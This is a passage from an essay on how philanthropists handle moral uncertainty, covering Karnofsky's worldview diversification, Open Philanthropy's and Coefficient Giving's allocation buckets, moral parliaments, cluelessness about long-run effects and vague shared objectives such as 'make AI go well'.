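He begins with the case against spreading bets. Open Philanthropy had estimated that campaigns could spare 200 hens from cages for each dollar, which he converts to roughly one year of hen life for each cent. GiveWell's top charity prevented the loss of a year of human life for about $100. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it matters 1% as much, they still do 100 times as much, but if hens don't matter, they do none. The two are about equally good only if the value of a hen's year falls in a narrow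 range between 1% and zero, so one of them is probably far better. A philanthropist also has less reason than an investor to spread her bets, because doing no good isn't like going bankrupt.

Karnofsky's main reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields like farm animal welfare, beyond a certain point, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews and ten equal grants, and a single grant does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving one grant to each worldview does 14 units of good, while putting all the money into the best one does only 10. On these assumptions, concentrating the money is better only if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others. Karnofsky accepts that the argument fails when one worldview is orders of magnitude better, but he thought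 the plausible ones were roughly comparable.

He offers a second argument to people who think worldviews can't be compared. If people with different values had to agree on how to spend money before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever ends up with a fortune will put some of it into the causes that matter most to each of the others. Under the same guess about returns, the rich person gives up half the good she could have done by her own standard, while the others gain a great deal by theirs. This agreement seems fair between people, but it is less clear that a person owes the same fairness to moral views she merely considers possible.

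By 2018 Open Philanthropy was planning to divide its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants. It expected at least half to go to buckets concerned with the long-term future and about a tenth to "straightforward charity" (GiveWell's recommendations). One reason for including straightforward charity was that its board would otherwise have worried more about deceiving itself.

Open Philanthropy also described an "outlier opportunities" principle. Suppose cage-free campaigns do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, and the usual global health charity improves one year for $500. Suppose someone then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two years of life per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant but less than half as good as the campaigns, so a donor who ranked all grants on a single scale would fund the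 campaigns instead, as long as they could use the money. Open Philanthropy thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway.

Critics have attacked the list of buckets. *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* doubts that the bucket for helping only humans in the near term is justified, on the grounds that there is little real uncertainty about whether we should ignore animals. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare* points to Karnofsky's own figures, by which animal work might dominate even if hens matter far less than people. Open Philanthropy argued in defence that a person can believe chickens are conscious and still leave them out, because she has special obligations to other humans or distrusts guesses about chickens' moral weight. This position is coherent, but the critics are right that a view shouldn't get a tenth or a third of the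 money just because it is on the list.

Coefficient Giving currently lists four worldviews, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and animals. It says it generally allocates money by how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula. It directed more than $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In *Eric Dalva’s Quick takes*, a forum user says that Coefficient Giving used to publish an overview of its giving and now features only selected grants. If so, outsiders can't easily work out how much weight each worldview gets.

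None of this applies to most donors. Karnofsky didn't think that someone giving $100,000 a year should diversify, because her donations are too small to run into diminishing returns. If a thousand such donors each support the view they find most convincing, their combined money is divided among different views anyway.

### A parliament of moral views

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral view has seats in proportion to one's credence in it. The director's parliament would have 50 delegates for A, 30 for B and 20 for C.

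If each delegate votes only for their favourite project, X wins with 50 votes. If each gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, W wins with 130 points, against 100 for X and 70 for Y, because W is the second choice of both A's and C's delegates. The director still has to choose a voting rule, and no view about what is good determines which one she should use.

Bargaining can do better than dividing the budget. If the delegates start with the shares their credences would give them, and half the money always does half as much good, then A's and C's delegates each agree to move $2 million from their own favourite into W.

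| | X | Y | W | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by credence | $5m | $2m | $3m | 66.5 | 18.5 | 36.5 |
| After the trade | $3m | $0 | $7m | 68.5 | 38.5 | 38.5 |

The result is better on all three views, and nobody had to compare a point on A with a point on C. The starting shares still matter. If each view had begun with a third of the money, every delegate would have preferred to put the full $10 million into W. Open Philanthropy considered a similar approach, treating worldviews as agents that could agree to give each other more money when it was especially valuable.

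Multiplying C's scores by 1,000 changes nothing in this parliament, because C's delegates have the same preferences and the same 20 seats as before. That protects the director from spending her whole budget on one view just because it implies enormous stakes. But if she thinks the stakes really are that large, it also prevents her from acting on that belief.

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets people try this with their own credences. Users describe each worldview with numbers, such as how much moral status it gives to animals, and then choose a method for resolving the disagreement. The default settings include diminishing returns to extra money, which leads to more diversified budgets. Both an undecided person and a family that disagrees about which health charity to support can use the tool.

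The team's Cross-Cause Fund uses the same approach on real donations. Its model scores each charitable fund under 14 worldviews, combines the worldviews using nine different methods, and takes a weighted average of the resulting allocations. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one method, but someone has to choose the nine methods and their weights. In the director's case, giving equal weight to My Favorite Theory and expected value would split the money between X and W.

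The choice can affect the allocation more than the facts do. One reader was sceptical of putting 46 per cent into animal welfare when AI might soon make much of that work irrelevant. Rethink Priorities replied that its model already lowers the estimated cost-effectiveness of work outside AI by 40 per cent, a figure based on informal conversations and the staff's own judgement. Raising the discount to 90 per cent doesn't substantially change the share for animals or send much more to AI, partly because some of the 14 worldviews penalise long shots or give no weight to the distant future. Those worldviews keep their influence on the allocation however poor the options outside AI become.

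### The danger in maximising

In a September 2022 essay, Karnofsky warned that effective altruism is about maximisation and that "maximization is perilous". Someone who maximises one thing will sacrifice everything else for it, so she needs to be right about what to maximise. Yet people in the movement don't agree on what "the most good" means. He thought most of them avoided the danger by being moderate and caring about other things too. After FTX collapsed two months later, Karnofsky said he had become more concerned and would make the reassuring part of the essay much less reassuring.

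Dividing the budget limits how much money goes to a mistaken view, but it doesn't stop anyone from lying or stealing to raise that money. Constraints do, by ruling out such actions before options are compared.

Someone who cares only about results can still accept constraints. Suppose a fundraiser sometimes concludes that misleading a donor would do more good than harm. If she is right, she gains 10 units, but if she is wrong, she loses 20 because donors stop trusting her charity. She should follow her judgement only if it is right more than two-thirds of the time, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. *Managing risks while trying to do good* points out that even sincere altruists want status, and that others often give it to them for trying to do good, before anyone has seen the consequences.

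A defender of maximising can correctly reply that the fundraiser would have told the truth if she had counted the loss of trust. But people who maximise badly usually think they are doing it well, so a rule that works only when the calculation is right gives little protection. If honesty were only a heavily weighted objective, the fundraiser could always persuade herself that this time the gain was large enough.

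A better reply is that people who give up maximising may become complacent. If one charity prevents ten times as many deaths as another for the same money, a donor who settles for "good enough" may let many people die. Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, notes that many effective altruists already back away quite a bit from maximising, and suggests distinguishing stronger and weaker forms of effective altruism by how far people accept it. The director could maximise when she ranks honest grant proposals and refuse to do so when someone proposes a fraud. Constraints make the outcome worse only when breaking them would have done more good, and she will seldom be able to tell when that is.

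### When nobody can foresee the effects

Even if the director settles on one fully specified objective, maximising total welfare over all of time, she may be unable to rank two charities. Most of the consequences of any action are unforeseeable, and they may be much larger than the ones we can foresee. Greaves's *Cluelessness* discusses this problem, which the philosopher James Lenman had earlier raised as an objection to the view that consequences decide what we should do.

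Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that uncertainty about an act's long-term effects is sometimes harmless. If you help someone cross the road, you delay a few drivers, and that may eventually change which children are born. One of them might become a tyrant or prevent a war. You have no more reason to expect one outcome than the other, so you can treat them as equally likely and ignore both. She calls this simple cluelessness.

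In the harder cases, which she calls complex, we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Preventing child deaths may increase a country's population, or it may lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population could produce more inventions or put more strain on the government. These possibilities don't mirror each other, so the director can't assume they cancel out.

Suppose one charity would prevent 20 deaths this decade and another would prevent 10. Reasonable estimates of the long-run effect of choosing the first over the second range from 500 lives lost to 500 lives gained. If the director can treat those gains and losses as equally likely, the first charity is better by 10 lives. If she can't, some reasonable estimates favour the first charity and others favour the second. She then can't use her objective to choose, even though it is clear, and a perfect trial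 of what both charities achieve this decade wouldn't change that.

One response is that she has to decide anyway, so she should make her best guess and act on it. People who say this doubt that ordinary uncertainty is sharply different from a special kind that we can't express as a probability. They may be right, but a guess of +30 lives and a guess of −30 lead to opposite grants, and she may have no reason to prefer either guess. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) instead argues that Greaves underestimates the problem and that her distinction fails.

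Others respond by choosing work aimed mainly at long-run effects, such as preventing extinction, because they think we at least know which direction we want to push in. But people who expect the future to be bad disagree about that direction, and a project meant to make AI safer could help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

The director can also ignore effects after a certain date. Five of the 14 worldviews in Rethink Priorities' model are "clueless" and ignore everything more than 100 years away, and together they get 30 per cent of the credence. A cutoff makes ranking possible, but if she chooses it only because she can't forecast further, she has changed her objective to fit the limits of her forecasts.

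In practice, people tend to leave out effects that their methods can't model. One reader of the Cross-Cause Fund announcement argued that cage-free campaigns change how much land farmers use for feed, and so affect ants and termites in the soil. He estimated that this effect matters much more than the benefit to the hens, but had little idea whether it is good or bad. Rethink Priorities replied that it doesn't model such indirect effects because it has no consistent framework for doing so. The reader pointed out that it does model effects more than 500 years from now. Rethink Priorities answered that researchers already have models of extinction risk and broadly agree that reducing the risk is good, whereas nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. That is a fair reason to treat the two differently in a first version of a model, but it doesn't show that the effect on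 soil animals is small enough to leave out of the ranking.

### Leaving the objective vague on purpose

People who can't agree on an objective may do better not to state one. They can still agree on what to do, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, people may all support a law to protect an endangered species, though one thinks God made it, another hopes to find medicines in it and a third just likes it. They can pass the law without settling who is right, and nobody has to lose an argument about their deepest beliefs.

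Coefficient Giving reached an agreement of this kind in July 2026, when it raised its funding for GiveWell's recommendations that year from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives several reasons, including an expectation of more money in future years. Chief executive Alexander Berger also saw GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modestly valuable form of worldview diversification, but his colleague Otis Reid thought the ordinary cost-effectiveness comparison had already captured that benefit. They could leave this disagreement unresolved because both supported the grant.

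Sunstein was mainly interested in agreement on particular decisions. People can also agree on an abstract phrase and disagree about what it requires, as they do about freedom of speech. "Do the most good" and "make AI go well" are phrases of this kind, and agreement on them can hold a coalition together for years if its members mostly spend their own money or keep finding projects they all like. An AI project that serves several possible end states is especially useful for such a coalition. The members may also learn something in the meantime that brings their views closer together.

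People with different objectives come into conflict when they share a budget larger than the cost of the projects they all support. Suppose two donors each put $5 million into a fund to "make AI go well". The first cares only about people alive today, and the second cares mostly about future generations. Both want to spend $4 million on testing new models for dangerous capabilities, so they agree for the first year. They then disagree about how the manager should spend the other $6 million. The first donor wants to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, and the second wants an underground refuge.

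The phrase they agreed on doesn't help the manager choose, so in effect she chooses by her own objective. The donors could avoid this without discussing population ethics, by each controlling $3 million or by returning whatever they can't agree to spend. But they would need to know that they disagree. If the first donor learns this only when the manager announces the refuge, that donor can fairly complain that she has been paying for somebody else's objective.
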